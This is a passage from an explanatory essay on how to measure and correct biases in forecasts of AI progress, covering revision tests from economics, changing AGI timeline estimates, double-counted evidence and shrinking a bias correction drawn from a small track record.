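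Until a milestone is reached, the only dated predictions of it that we can score are those that expected it too early. Simon's deadline for human-level AI passed in 1985, so we know that he was too optimistic. If one of his contemporaries said that it would take 200 years, we can't yet tell whether that was too late. The failures of Simon and Minsky therefore show that experts can be far too optimistic, but not that most people were.

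Dillon avoided the problem by including the questions that were still open. For each of the 41 date questions, he looked up the crowd's probability that the event would happen by the time of his analysis. This was at least 25% for 11 of them. Using the lowest probability in each band he reports, the expected number of these 11 events to have happened was at least 5.75, and four had. Judging by the comments, he thought a fifth perhaps should have counted. The full set suggests that the crowd expected events slightly too early, if anything, although the six early arrivals out of seven had suggested that it expected them too late.

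A forecaster can apply this method to her own record. She lists every forecast she has made, including those still unresolved, and notes the probability she gave each event of happening by today. The sum of these probabilities is the number of events she should expect to have happened by now if she is unbiased. Counting only the resolved forecasts would measure how surprised she has been rather than whether she is biased.

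### Who was too slow, and about what

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than domain experts did in the 2022 tournament, but this difference may not last. On the LEAP panel in 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030. But the panel's experts have usually predicted more progress than its superforecasters when the two groups disagreed.

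In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks and scored slightly worse than the others, though Epoch AI found the difference too small to be statistically significant. Three members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. According to the AI Futures Project, each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress. A forecaster in this group who moved all her dates earlier because she thought forecasters generally underestimate progress would be correcting for other people's bias.

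The subject of a forecast makes at least as much difference. In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, checked their answers and judged them about right overall. But according to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language more quickly. By then AI could write a school essay but couldn't fold laundry. When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, researchers expected it to take years for AI to write school-level history essays, but ChatGPT could write them within months. Someone forecasting a milestone that requires robots therefore has little reason to apply a correction based on errors about language.

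Forecasters have underestimated revenue more consistently than anything else. The AI Digest respondents were too low by almost half. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or output by now, and there hasn't been one.

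The direction of the errors has also changed over time. Forecasters expected slightly too much progress before 2021 and far too little in 2021 and 2022. For 2025, one crowd was close on most benchmarks. By 2026, a different crowd's forecasts were too low again, though on questions where underestimates tend to show up first. A forecaster who corrected for the pre-2021 errors would have moved her dates later, just before language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. With so few distinct periods, a measured bias may reflect one unusual stretch of progress that affected many questions.

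All this evidence concerns forecasts over months or a few years. Open Philanthropy found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that resolved in less than a year and those that took about two, but both periods are short. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AI will match human workers, because one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what workers do. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as an example. If forecasters like these are wrong about one benchmark, that is good evidence of how they will err on the next, but much weaker evidence of how they will err on when AI will match human workers.

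The 2022 tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will provide a closer test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

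## What a run of revisions to AI timelines shows

Most forecast dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so we can't measure their errors yet. We can look at revisions instead, and for several years most of them were towards earlier dates. Some people conclude that forecasters are updating too slowly and should move their dates even earlier now. To judge that, we need to know what revisions would look like if forecasters updated properly. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates.

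### Tests for slow updating

If a forecaster uses all her information, her last revision should not help anyone predict her next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test that requires only a series of forecasts of the same event. In its simplest form, it is the regression

*r*ₜ = *a* + *λr*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the latest revision, *r*ₜ₋₁ is the one before it, *a* is a constant and *u*ₜ is the part that the last revision doesn't predict. If *λ* is zero, the forecaster passes. If it is positive, she is responding to news in instalments. If it is negative, she tends to take back part of each revision.

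Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982. They thought the pattern fitted forecasters who avoid large, rapid changes because they don't want to look inconsistent.

The size of *λ* matters as much as its sign. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, studied three-month revisions to forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. Their baseline *λ* was 0.40 for the average forecast in each country and 0.20 for individual forecasters. If an individual forecaster has just cut her growth forecast by one percentage point, we should expect her to cut it by about another fifth of a point over the next three months.

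Revisions have only a weak tendency to continue in the same direction from one year to the next. If quarterly revisions follow the regression with *λ* = 0.20, the expected revision next year is about 6% of this year's total, in the same direction. With *λ* = 0.40, it is about 15%. Someone who expects to repeat all of last year's revision is assuming far more persistence than economists have found in growth forecasts.

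A second test compares revisions with errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the forecast error on the revision that came just before it:

error = *a* + *β* × revision + noise.

A positive *β* means forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. The two economists estimated *β* at 1.2 for forecasts of US inflation about a year ahead. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation was on average 1.2 points above the new forecast.

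Suppose people keep a weight of *λ* on their old forecast and put the rest on *x*, the best forecast given all the news. The new forecast is then *λ* × old + (1 − *λ*) × *x*, and it differs from *x* by *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times the revision. A ratio of 1.2 implies a *λ* of about 0.55, so the average forecast moved only about 45% of the way to *x*.

Lifland moved his forecast of when an AI would win Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033. If the 2025 medal counts, that revision corrected 64% of his original error, but this is a single case. Human-level AI has no outcome yet, so forecasts of it can only be tested using their revisions.

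### Crowds and individuals

A group's average forecast can move too slowly even when its individual members move theirs too far. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the errors-on-revisions test to 22 series of US forecasts. For the average forecast, *β* was positive in 17 of them. For individual forecasters it was negative in 14, which means that their revisions typically overshot. For growth in nominal GDP (the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation), *β* was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

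Both results can hold because forecasters have different information. Suppose four forecasters each learn a different fact, and each fact is a reason to expect a milestone one year earlier. Someone who knew all four facts would move their forecast four years earlier. Each forecaster knows only one and should move one year, but overreacts and moves a year and a half. The average forecast also moves a year and a half, two and a half years less than the four facts together justify. It will keep moving earlier as the facts spread, even though every forecaster overreacted to the fact they knew. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more strongly than is rational.

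Slow movement in the Metaculus median is therefore poor evidence that any one forecaster is slow. A forecaster who moves her own date earlier because the crowd has lagged may add to an overreaction of her own. But the evidence on individuals is mixed. Dovern and colleagues found that individuals' revisions tended to continue in the same direction, while Bordalo and colleagues mostly found overreaction, with exceptions for unemployment and short-term interest rates. Even for US economic growth, the sign of Bordalo and colleagues' estimate depended on which of two surveys they used. An AI forecaster can't apply a correction from economics without knowing whether she tends to underreact or overreact.

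A third test measures how much a probability moves in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the fact that a coherent person who changes her beliefs must, on average, become more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty at a probability *p* can be measured by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. On average, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty.

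Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% that a milestone will arrive by 2035. If she jumps to 70%, her movement is 0.2², or 0.04, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21. If she gets to 70% in four steps of five points, her movement is only 0.01 for the same fall in uncertainty. If she often moves like this, that would suggest she reacts too slowly. If she instead goes from 50% to 60%, back to 50%, up to 60% and back again, her movement is 0.04, but she is no more certain than when she started. If she does that often, she is probably overreacting.

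A single forecaster's revisions can't settle the question, because the equality holds only on average. The small, steady revisions in the earlier hazard example were coherent. Forecasts of distant events may also move too much. Market prices tend to move too much when signals are weak, as they usually are long before an event resolves, and too little when signals are strong.

### How AI timelines have changed

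The best-known series of expert timelines comes from surveys of AI researchers run by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. Metaculus has a longer record with more frequent updates, and several individual forecasters have published successive dates. The milestones differ, so dates in different rows of this table are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date (when forecast) |
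|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2138 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | About 2070 (2020), 2031 (early 2025), October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | Transformative AI | About 2060 (before 2022), about 2050 (2022) |
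| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead writer of AI 2027 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 (April 2025), around 2030 (November 2025) |

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions on many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. Assembling the car involves robotics, where AI has often advanced more slowly than people expected, so the forecast date may be later than it would be for purely mental work.

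The wording of a question can change a forecast more than several years of news. In 2023 the researchers' median for machines doing every task was 69 years earlier than their median for machines taking over every occupation, although the two milestones sound almost the same. A commenter under *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* saw such gaps as evidence that most experts have no model behind their dates, but after looking at the survey again was less sure that this would convince a sceptic. If phrasing can change a respondent's answer by decades, we may learn little from a 13-year revision between surveys about how she handles evidence. AI Impacts also surveyed a new set of respondents each time, so some of the change could come from who replied.

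The LEAP panel avoids that problem by asking the same people a question twice. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

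Individual forecasters moved in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those shares apply to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five. The panel as a whole moved towards expecting a larger impact, especially the superforecasters, but many members lowered their forecasts after the same nine months of news.

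The LEAP question suits these tests because experts answer it with probabilities, from which the institute calculates an average level. Conservation of expected evidence applies exactly to such averages, but not to median dates. However, two rounds give only one revision per person, and Nordhaus's test requires at least two. The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence is newer still. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists, and if so expected this in 2050. To meet the institute's standard, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

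The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how a change of definition can look like a revision. In AI 2027 its members forecast a "superhuman coder". They now forecast an "automated coder", a slightly weaker system but good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They also now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, after realising they had not been clear about this before. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even if their view of the technology had not changed.

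### Repeating last year's revision

Suppose a forecaster's rule is to assume that next year's revision will equal last year's and to make it now. If her last two forecasts were *f*₁ and *f*₂, she publishes *f*₂ + (*f*₂ − *f*₁).

This rule would have helped Lifland in 2022. He had just moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050, so the rule would have given 2040. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Part of the difference is that a superhuman coder would probably come before transformative AI, but his view had clearly moved a long way in the direction the rule predicted. The rule would also have given Metaculus users the right direction for most of the period from 2020 to early 2025, as their median went from about 50 years away to about six.

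If people keep using the rule, it eventually gives dates that have already passed. The Metaculus median moved about 40 years earlier over five years, or about eight years earlier per year. Applying the rule in early 2025 to a median of 2031 gives 2023. The AI Impacts median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the rule would change 2047 to 2034 and, a year later, to 2021.

A forecaster could avoid this by extrapolating the time remaining instead. Over five years, the time remaining on Metaculus fell from 50 years to six, or by about 35% a year. Another year at that rate would have left 3.9 years in early 2026, for a median near the end of 2029. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, still about six years away. Over the previous year and a half, the median date had moved later by roughly as much time as had passed. Waiting alone has the same effect in the hazard example, so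 the crowd had not necessarily become more pessimistic about progress.

The rule does worst at turning points. An April 2026 comparison covers AI forecasters who had each given at least two dates for AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier, although Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, was an exception. During 2025, almost everyone moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd. Only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

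If they had followed the rule in early 2025, most of these forecasters would have moved their forecasts to earlier dates just before they actually revised them to later ones. The opposite would have happened at the start of 2026. The comparison is rough because its compiler grouped the forecasts into four periods, accepted somewhat different definitions of human-level AI and had to estimate some of the uncertainty ranges. But the reversals don't depend on fine details.

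The rule helps only if each revision is likely enough to repeat the last. Suppose each yearly revision is the same size as the one before and goes in the same direction with probability *q*, or in the opposite direction otherwise. A forecaster who ignores the rule will always be one revision away from next year's forecast. One who follows it will match next year's forecast if the trend continues and be two revisions away if it reverses. Her average distance is therefore 2(1 − *q*) revisions, so the rule helps only if *q* is above a half. If she squares the distances to give large misses more weight, *q* has to be above three quarters.

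If a forecaster repeats only part of her last revision, the best share to repeat is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the chance that her next revision will go in the same direction. If that chance is 60%, she should repeat a fifth of the last revision, and if it is 50%, none. The rule only brings her closer to next year's forecast, which helps only if that forecast is closer to the truth.

Nobody can estimate *q* well from these series. Distinguishing a *λ* of 0.20 from zero by the usual statistical standard takes about 96 revisions, or nearly a century at one revision a year. A *λ* of 0.40 takes about 21 revisions. Adding forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they all respond to the same model releases. The April comparison shows two reversals in a row, which would happen one time in four if coin flips decided the directions.

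The compiler of the comparison recognised that a coherent person can't predict the direction of her own updates on average. He still thought the history of revisions gave him a sense of how he and others might update soon, and he counted that as evidence for updating now. This is reasonable if other people's revisions reveal something he hadn't considered. But the revisions themselves changed direction twice in about a year, and someone who had followed the same reasoning at the end of 2025 would have moved the wrong way.

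Lifland's forecasts had been moving earlier for years, but in 2025 he set his median at 2030, later than his model's output, to allow for unknown flaws in the model. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He still makes such an adjustment, but a smaller one, because he and his colleagues have tested their current model more thoroughly. The milestone hasn't arrived, so his view of the first adjustment could change again.

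### Rational learning that looks like bias

A long run of revisions in one direction can come from a forecaster who learns as fast as her evidence allows. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) argue this about professional economic forecasters, who fail many of the tests above. The tests usually assume that forecasters know the process that generates the data. In practice, forecasters have to learn about that process from the data, which may contain little information about its long-run behaviour.

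Farmer and colleagues' main example is the interest rate on three-month US government debt. From 1981 to 2019 the rate mostly fell, and forecasters kept forecasting it too high. The researchers simulate learners who update by the rules of probability and use data going back to the early 1950s. The learners know that rates have both temporary swings and lasting shifts, but not how large the lasting shifts are. In 1951 they think large lasting shifts are unlikely, which was reasonable after the gold standard had long kept rates fairly stable. The learners' forecasts show the same bias and predictable errors as the real ones.

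Quarterly movements in the rate mostly reflect the temporary swings, so forecasters learn very little about the lasting shifts from each quarter. In a further simulation, Farmer and colleagues generated the data, so they knew the true process. After 70 years of learning, the simulated forecasters were still far from the truth. They appeared to underreact to news if they started out expecting shifts to fade too quickly, and to overreact if they started out expecting shifts to last too long. The errors disappeared only when their starting beliefs happened to be centred on the truth.

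We can build a much simpler version for AI. Suppose a milestone will arrive on average in 2035 if progress is fast and in 2060 if it is slow. A forecaster gives the fast case a 20% chance, so her mean forecast is 2055. Each year brings either good or disappointing results, and the chance of good results is two-thirds if progress is fast and one-third if it is slow.

Suppose the first four years all bring good results. Each one doubles her odds on the fast case, and her mean goes from 2055 to 2051.7, then 2047.5, 2043.3 and 2040. These four revisions all go in the same direction and add up to 15 years, but they give her no reason to continue the trend, because her current estimate already uses all her evidence. She now thinks there is a 60% chance of another good year, which would move her mean 2.2 years earlier, and a 40% chance of a disappointing one, which would move it 3.3 years later.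 Weighted by their probabilities, these shifts cancel out, so she should stay at 2040.

At the start, she would have given four good years in a row only about a 5% chance. Such a run would be suspicious if many forecasters had each had one with separate evidence, but AI forecasters all saw the same four years. If those years were unusually good, everyone who began with similar beliefs would have a similar run of revisions, so the number of people who revised would add little evidence that they were all too slow.

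Even if the tests show that past errors were predictable, forecasters may not be able to use that to improve their forecasts. In a 2022 presentation, Farmer and colleagues quote the economist Anna Cieslak's warning that an analyst looking back knows of a statistical relationship that was much harder to discover at the time. They also cite Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse, although the revisions helped to explain past errors. Their finding is close to a direct test of the rule above, though in economics.

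The argument could excuse almost any persistent error, since some starting belief will make the error look rational. Farmer and colleagues reply that their learners start with a wide range of possibilities, and that the learners' beliefs in 1951 fit the history up to then. The learners' errors would have been about as large if they had started with no preference among the possibilities. An AI forecaster who claims the same defence should be able to state what she believed at the start and why that belief was reasonable. Todd couldn't use this defence for his mistake about exponential growth, since he already had the numbers he needed.

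Forecasters learn quickly when a process repeats or its fluctuations don't last. Benchmark forecasting is closer to this case, because a forecaster can make several forecasts a year and soon see how accurate they were. She may be able to find and correct a bias in them within a few years. When she forecasts the date of human-level AI, she gets only a little evidence each year about the long-run pace of progress, and she may not learn whether her starting beliefs were wrong until the milestone is close.

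### Counting the same evidence more than once

A run of revisions can also mean that the forecaster has revised too far and should move back, like the listener in the earlier example, whose acquaintances all relied on the same piece of evidence. AI forecasters are especially prone to this error because there are few of them and they read each other's work.

Suppose a forecaster with a median of 2040 sees a striking result from a new model and moves to 2037, which is all the result justifies. A month later, the Metaculus median moves earlier because of the same result, and she moves to 2034. Then a colleague she respects announces a shorter timeline for the same reason, and she moves to 2031. She should go back to 2037, because she has counted one result three times. Under the rule above, she would instead move to 2028, because she has revised three times in the same direction.

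Some real runs of revisions rest on separate evidence. A commenter under *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described moving from a median of about 2050 to somewhere between 2030 and 2035. One step came when the commenter stopped relying on Metaculus and on what AI researchers said, and formed an independent view. Others came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed that language models kept improving as they grew. The commenter had thought there was a 30% chance that this improvement would stop. The last step came from Minerva, the Google model behind the 2022 jump on MATH, which removed the commenter's final reason for expecting a delay. But if the commenter had moved again because other forecasters shortened their timelines in response to Minerva, that would have counted the same result twice.

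The AI Futures Project's current approach shows how hard it can be to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Its members use three methods to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods independently gave almost the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. But all three extrapolate the same few years of progress, and he chose the inputs for each. The project's members acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

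Agreement among three methods should add less to a forecaster's confidence the more their errors are correlated. If each estimate has a standard deviation of three years and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of the three has a standard deviation of 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 2.8 years, only slightly better than a single method.

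His estimates also depend partly on other people's. He thinks AI's contribution to programming speed is doubling every five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months, but he chose a longer figure partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the growth was slower. Deferring to them makes sense if they know things he doesn't, but if they were also deferring to him, each could mistake his own opinion for outside evidence.

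A forecaster who updates too slowly will tend to keep moving in the same direction even without new information, while one who has counted the same evidence repeatedly will tend to move back once she notices. Forecasters had new reasons to move to later dates in 2025, since progress that year was slower than AI 2027 had described, though the change might also suggest that they had gone too far in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 they had new reasons to move earlier again. To tell which applies to her, a forecaster can list the cause of each revision and cross out any that appears twice. If several revisions had the same cause, she should work out again, from her original date, how far it should have moved her.

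## How large a correction a track record supports

To decide how far to shift a forecast, a forecaster needs past forecasts with known outcomes, and in AI she will usually have only a few. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a class of past forecasts that resemble the new one.
2. Measure their mean error and how widely the errors vary around it.
3. Shrink the mean error to allow for the small sample.
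4. Add the result to the new forecast.
5. Check on later forecasts whether the correction helped.

The third step matters most for AI, because a mean error measured on four forecasts is partly bias and partly luck.

### Shrinking a measured bias

Let *n* be the number of past errors and σ their standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the standard error of their mean is σ/√*n*. A forecaster who corrects by the full mean error removes her bias but adds the sampling error in her estimate of it. The correction makes her forecasts more accurate on average only if her true bias is larger than σ/√*n*.

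She can do better by applying part of the mean error. Before looking at her record, she decides how large a lasting bias is plausible. Let τ be the standard deviation of the biases she thinks possible, centred on zero. She then has two estimates of her bias, which are zero, with a variance of τ², and the measured mean, with a variance of σ²/*n*. If she weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, she gets

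correction = mean error × τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*).

The forecaster corrects for almost all of her mean error when her record is long, because σ²/*n* is then close to zero, and for little of it when her record is short and noisy.

The Hypermind forecasters' errors for June 2022 were +37.6 points on MATH, +10.4 on MMLU, −3.8 on adversarial CIFAR-10 and +2.3 on Something Something v2. The mean is 11.6 points, the standard deviation is 18.3 and the standard error is 9.1. Suppose τ is 5 points, meaning a forecaster thought her bias was about two-thirds likely to be within 5 points of zero. The share of the mean error to apply is 25 / (25 + 83), or 23%, which gives a correction of 2.7 points. The remaining squared bias, averaged over the biases she thought possible, would be 83 with the full correction, 25 with no correction and 19 with the shrunken correction.

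The size of the correction depends heavily on τ. It is 6.3 points if τ is 10 and 9.6 points if τ is 20. She could base τ on how much the average errors of comparable groups of forecasters differ. She should choose it before she looks at her own errors, or she will use them twice, once to set τ and again to calculate the correction.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which the errors on MATH and MMLU probably were not. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, σ²/*n* becomes

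σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

With ρ at 0.5, the standard error rises from 9.1 to 14.4 points and the correction falls to 1.2. More forecasts from the same period would help very little, because the squared standard error never falls below σ²ρ, which is 167 here. She should therefore apply no more than 13% of the mean error unless she has errors from other periods. Correlated errors also resemble each other, which makes the measured σ too small, so the right correction is even smaller than the one the formula gives.

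### Trying the correction on later forecasts

We can test both corrections on the four benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey that use percentage scores. This is only an illustration, not a published result. The forecasters were different people from those who made the 2022 errors, and four outcomes are a tiny sample.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Forecast | Full correction (+11.6) | Shrunken correction (+2.7) |
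|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | 99.6% | 90.7% |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% | 73.6% | 64.7% |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 60% | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 40% | 51.6% | 42.7% |
| Root-mean-square error (points) | | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.2 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more heavily. Both corrections lower it slightly. Even the best shift in hindsight, 6.6 points, would have lowered it only to 10.5, because most of the error varied from one benchmark to the next.

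The full correction's small gain depends on a single number, the OSWorld result, which Epoch AI first gave as 66.3% and later changed to 72.6%. With the first figure, the full correction raises the error from 11.1 points to 11.9, while the shrunken correction lowers it to 10.2.

A forecaster who treats both groups as one class now has eight errors, with a mean of 9.1 points. With τ still at 5, she should apply 48% of that, or 4.4 points. Her correction has grown even though the mean error fell, because she has more evidence that the bias is real. In *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, Harvey (2005) advises people who adjust forecasts to keep records of whether their past adjustments helped, and to have more than one person estimate the size of the adjustment.

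### Scores, time horizons and dates

The full correction raises the SWE-bench Verified forecast to 99.6%, and it would have raised a forecast of 90% to more than 100%. Adding a fixed number of points does not account for benchmark scores being harder to raise when few unsolved problems remain.

We can avoid this by measuring errors in log-odds. The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, a rise from 88% to 92% is slightly larger than a rise from 50% to 60%. The mean error in 2022 was 0.58, so the actual odds were on average about 1.8 times the forecast odds. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 turns 88% into 93% and 40% into 54%, and no corrected forecast can exceed 100%.

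With this full correction, the root-mean-square error for 2025 falls to 9.9 points. The shrunken correction gives 11.1 points if we set τ to 0.2, which is roughly 5 points for a score near 50%. But if we measure the misses in log-odds, the shrunken correction has the smallest error, at 0.62, compared with 0.65 for no correction and 0.67 for the full correction. Four outcomes are too few to show which correction is best.

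The true ceiling may also be below 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, in which case even 93% might be out of reach. A forecaster who knows the ceiling can calculate the odds relative to it rather than to 100%. Even without a correction, some respondents forecast a RE-Bench score above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible.

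Time horizons and revenue have no ceiling, and errors in forecasting them tend to grow with the quantity itself. Suppose a forecaster predicted that AI systems would complete two-hour tasks and they completed three-hour ones. If her next forecast is 20 hours, adding the missing hour gives 21, while multiplying by 1.5 gives 30. The AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was 1.9 times the median forecast, a difference of $14.4 billion. Adding $14.4 billion to a $1 billion forecast for a smaller company would make no sense.

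Ratios of outcomes to forecasts should be averaged as logarithms. If one outcome is twice the forecast and another is half, the plain average of the ratios is 1.25, which suggests a bias that isn't there. The average of their logarithms is zero.

Subtracting a fixed number of years also causes problems when a milestone is close. A correction of three years would move a milestone forecast for two years from now into the past. If earlier milestones took on average three quarters of the time a forecaster expected, she can instead shorten a two-year wait to 18 months. All these conversions keep the outcomes in the same order, so the converted median is still the median, but the mean has to be recalculated.

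### When the error depends on the forecast

A constant shift assumes that high and low forecasts have the same bias. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, tested this for business forecasts by fitting a line to past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast + residual.

They call forecasts efficient if β is 1. A joint test that α is 0 and β is 1 checks for both bias and inefficiency. If the forecasts fail the test, the fitted line provides the correction, because α + β × forecast is the best straight-line prediction of the outcome. On a graph, the correction shifts the line until the average error is zero and then rotates it until its slope is 1. If β is 0.8, the correction reduces a 10-point difference between two forecasts to 8 points.

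Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts:

(mean error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the residuals.

The correction can remove the first two parts of the error but not the third, the residual. One group's forecasts of US consumer spending from 1953 to 1963 were too low by an average of $8.8 billion, and the first part made up 76% of the total error and the second 12%. In the same group's forecasts of industrial production, the residual made up 95% of the total, so a correction could have removed only about 5%.

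Blanc (2016) shows in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* that estimating the line from *n* past forecasts multiplies the residual squared error by 1 + 1/(*n* − 3) when forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed. The residual grows by a tenth with 13 past forecasts and doubles with four. The correction is worth making only if *n* − 3 is larger than the residual divided by the sum of the other two parts of the squared error. By that rule, four past forecasts would have been enough for consumer spending, but industrial production would have needed 23. Blanc concludes that 10 to 20 are usually enough, though he recommends more if the data aren't normal.

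The four results from 2022 are too few to estimate a slope reliably. The fitted line is 45.9 + 0.36 × forecast, which would correct even a forecast of zero to 46%. MATH, with its low forecast and high result, largely determines the slope. On the 2025 forecasts, the line has a root-mean-square error of 12.4 points, no better than leaving the forecasts uncorrected. A forecaster with only four past errors should estimate just a constant shift and shrink it toward zero.

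Trends can also make forecasts look better than they are. Suppose a score starts at 20% and rises by 5 points one year, 15 the next, then 5 and 15 again, while a forecaster predicts a rise of 10 points each year. Her forecasts have a correlation of 0.92 with the outcomes, although she can't tell fast years from slow ones. Blanc finds that a trend shared by forecasts and outcomes hides errors in the slope and discusses removing the trend before fitting the line. For AI, this could mean comparing predicted gains with actual gains instead of predicted scores with actual scores.

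### Kahneman and Tversky's procedure

A forecaster with no usable record can still correct the common error of making extreme forecasts from weak evidence. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of an editor who is more impressed by a manuscript than by 95% of similar books, and so predicts sales in the top 5%. Book sales are hard to predict, so the best forecast is closer to the average.

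Their procedure starts with a reference class of similar cases and an estimate of how outcomes in that class are distributed. The expert then makes an intuitive forecast and estimates how predictable the outcomes are. Finally, she moves the forecast towards the class average. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If he thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, his predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast is

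4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

We can apply this to MATH, where Hypermind's forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points by June 2022. Suppose comparable benchmarks had gained 20 points on average over a similar period, and the forecasters could pick the faster-rising benchmark from a pair 70% of the time. Their predictability would be 0.4 and the corrected gain 14.4 points, giving a score of about 21%. That is better than their forecast of 12.7% but still far below the actual 50.3%.

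This procedure moves high forecasts down and low forecasts up, unlike a correction for bias. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who expected a gain of 50 points should lower the forecast to 32. Epoch AI's writer made this kind of mistake in 2025. He expected the best FrontierMath score to end the year clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% wasn't unreasonable. It ended at 40.7%, and he thinks he reacted too strongly to the jump made by OpenAI's o3.

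Kahneman and Tversky concede that such cautious forecasts will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, but they reply that someone with imperfect knowledge can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. They offer their procedure as a suggestion for better practice and say that nobody had systematically evaluated it. One reason they give for calculating a correction instead of choosing one by feel is that people who adjust a plan for delay usually stay too close to their first estimate.

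### Whether to shift the forecast or widen it

Whether a forecaster should shift her median or widen her intervals depends on where her misses fall. About 10% of outcomes should fall above an 80% interval and about 10% below it. If 15% fall on each side of her intervals, she should widen them. If 30% fall above and none below, she should shift the intervals upwards, and may then find that their width was about right.

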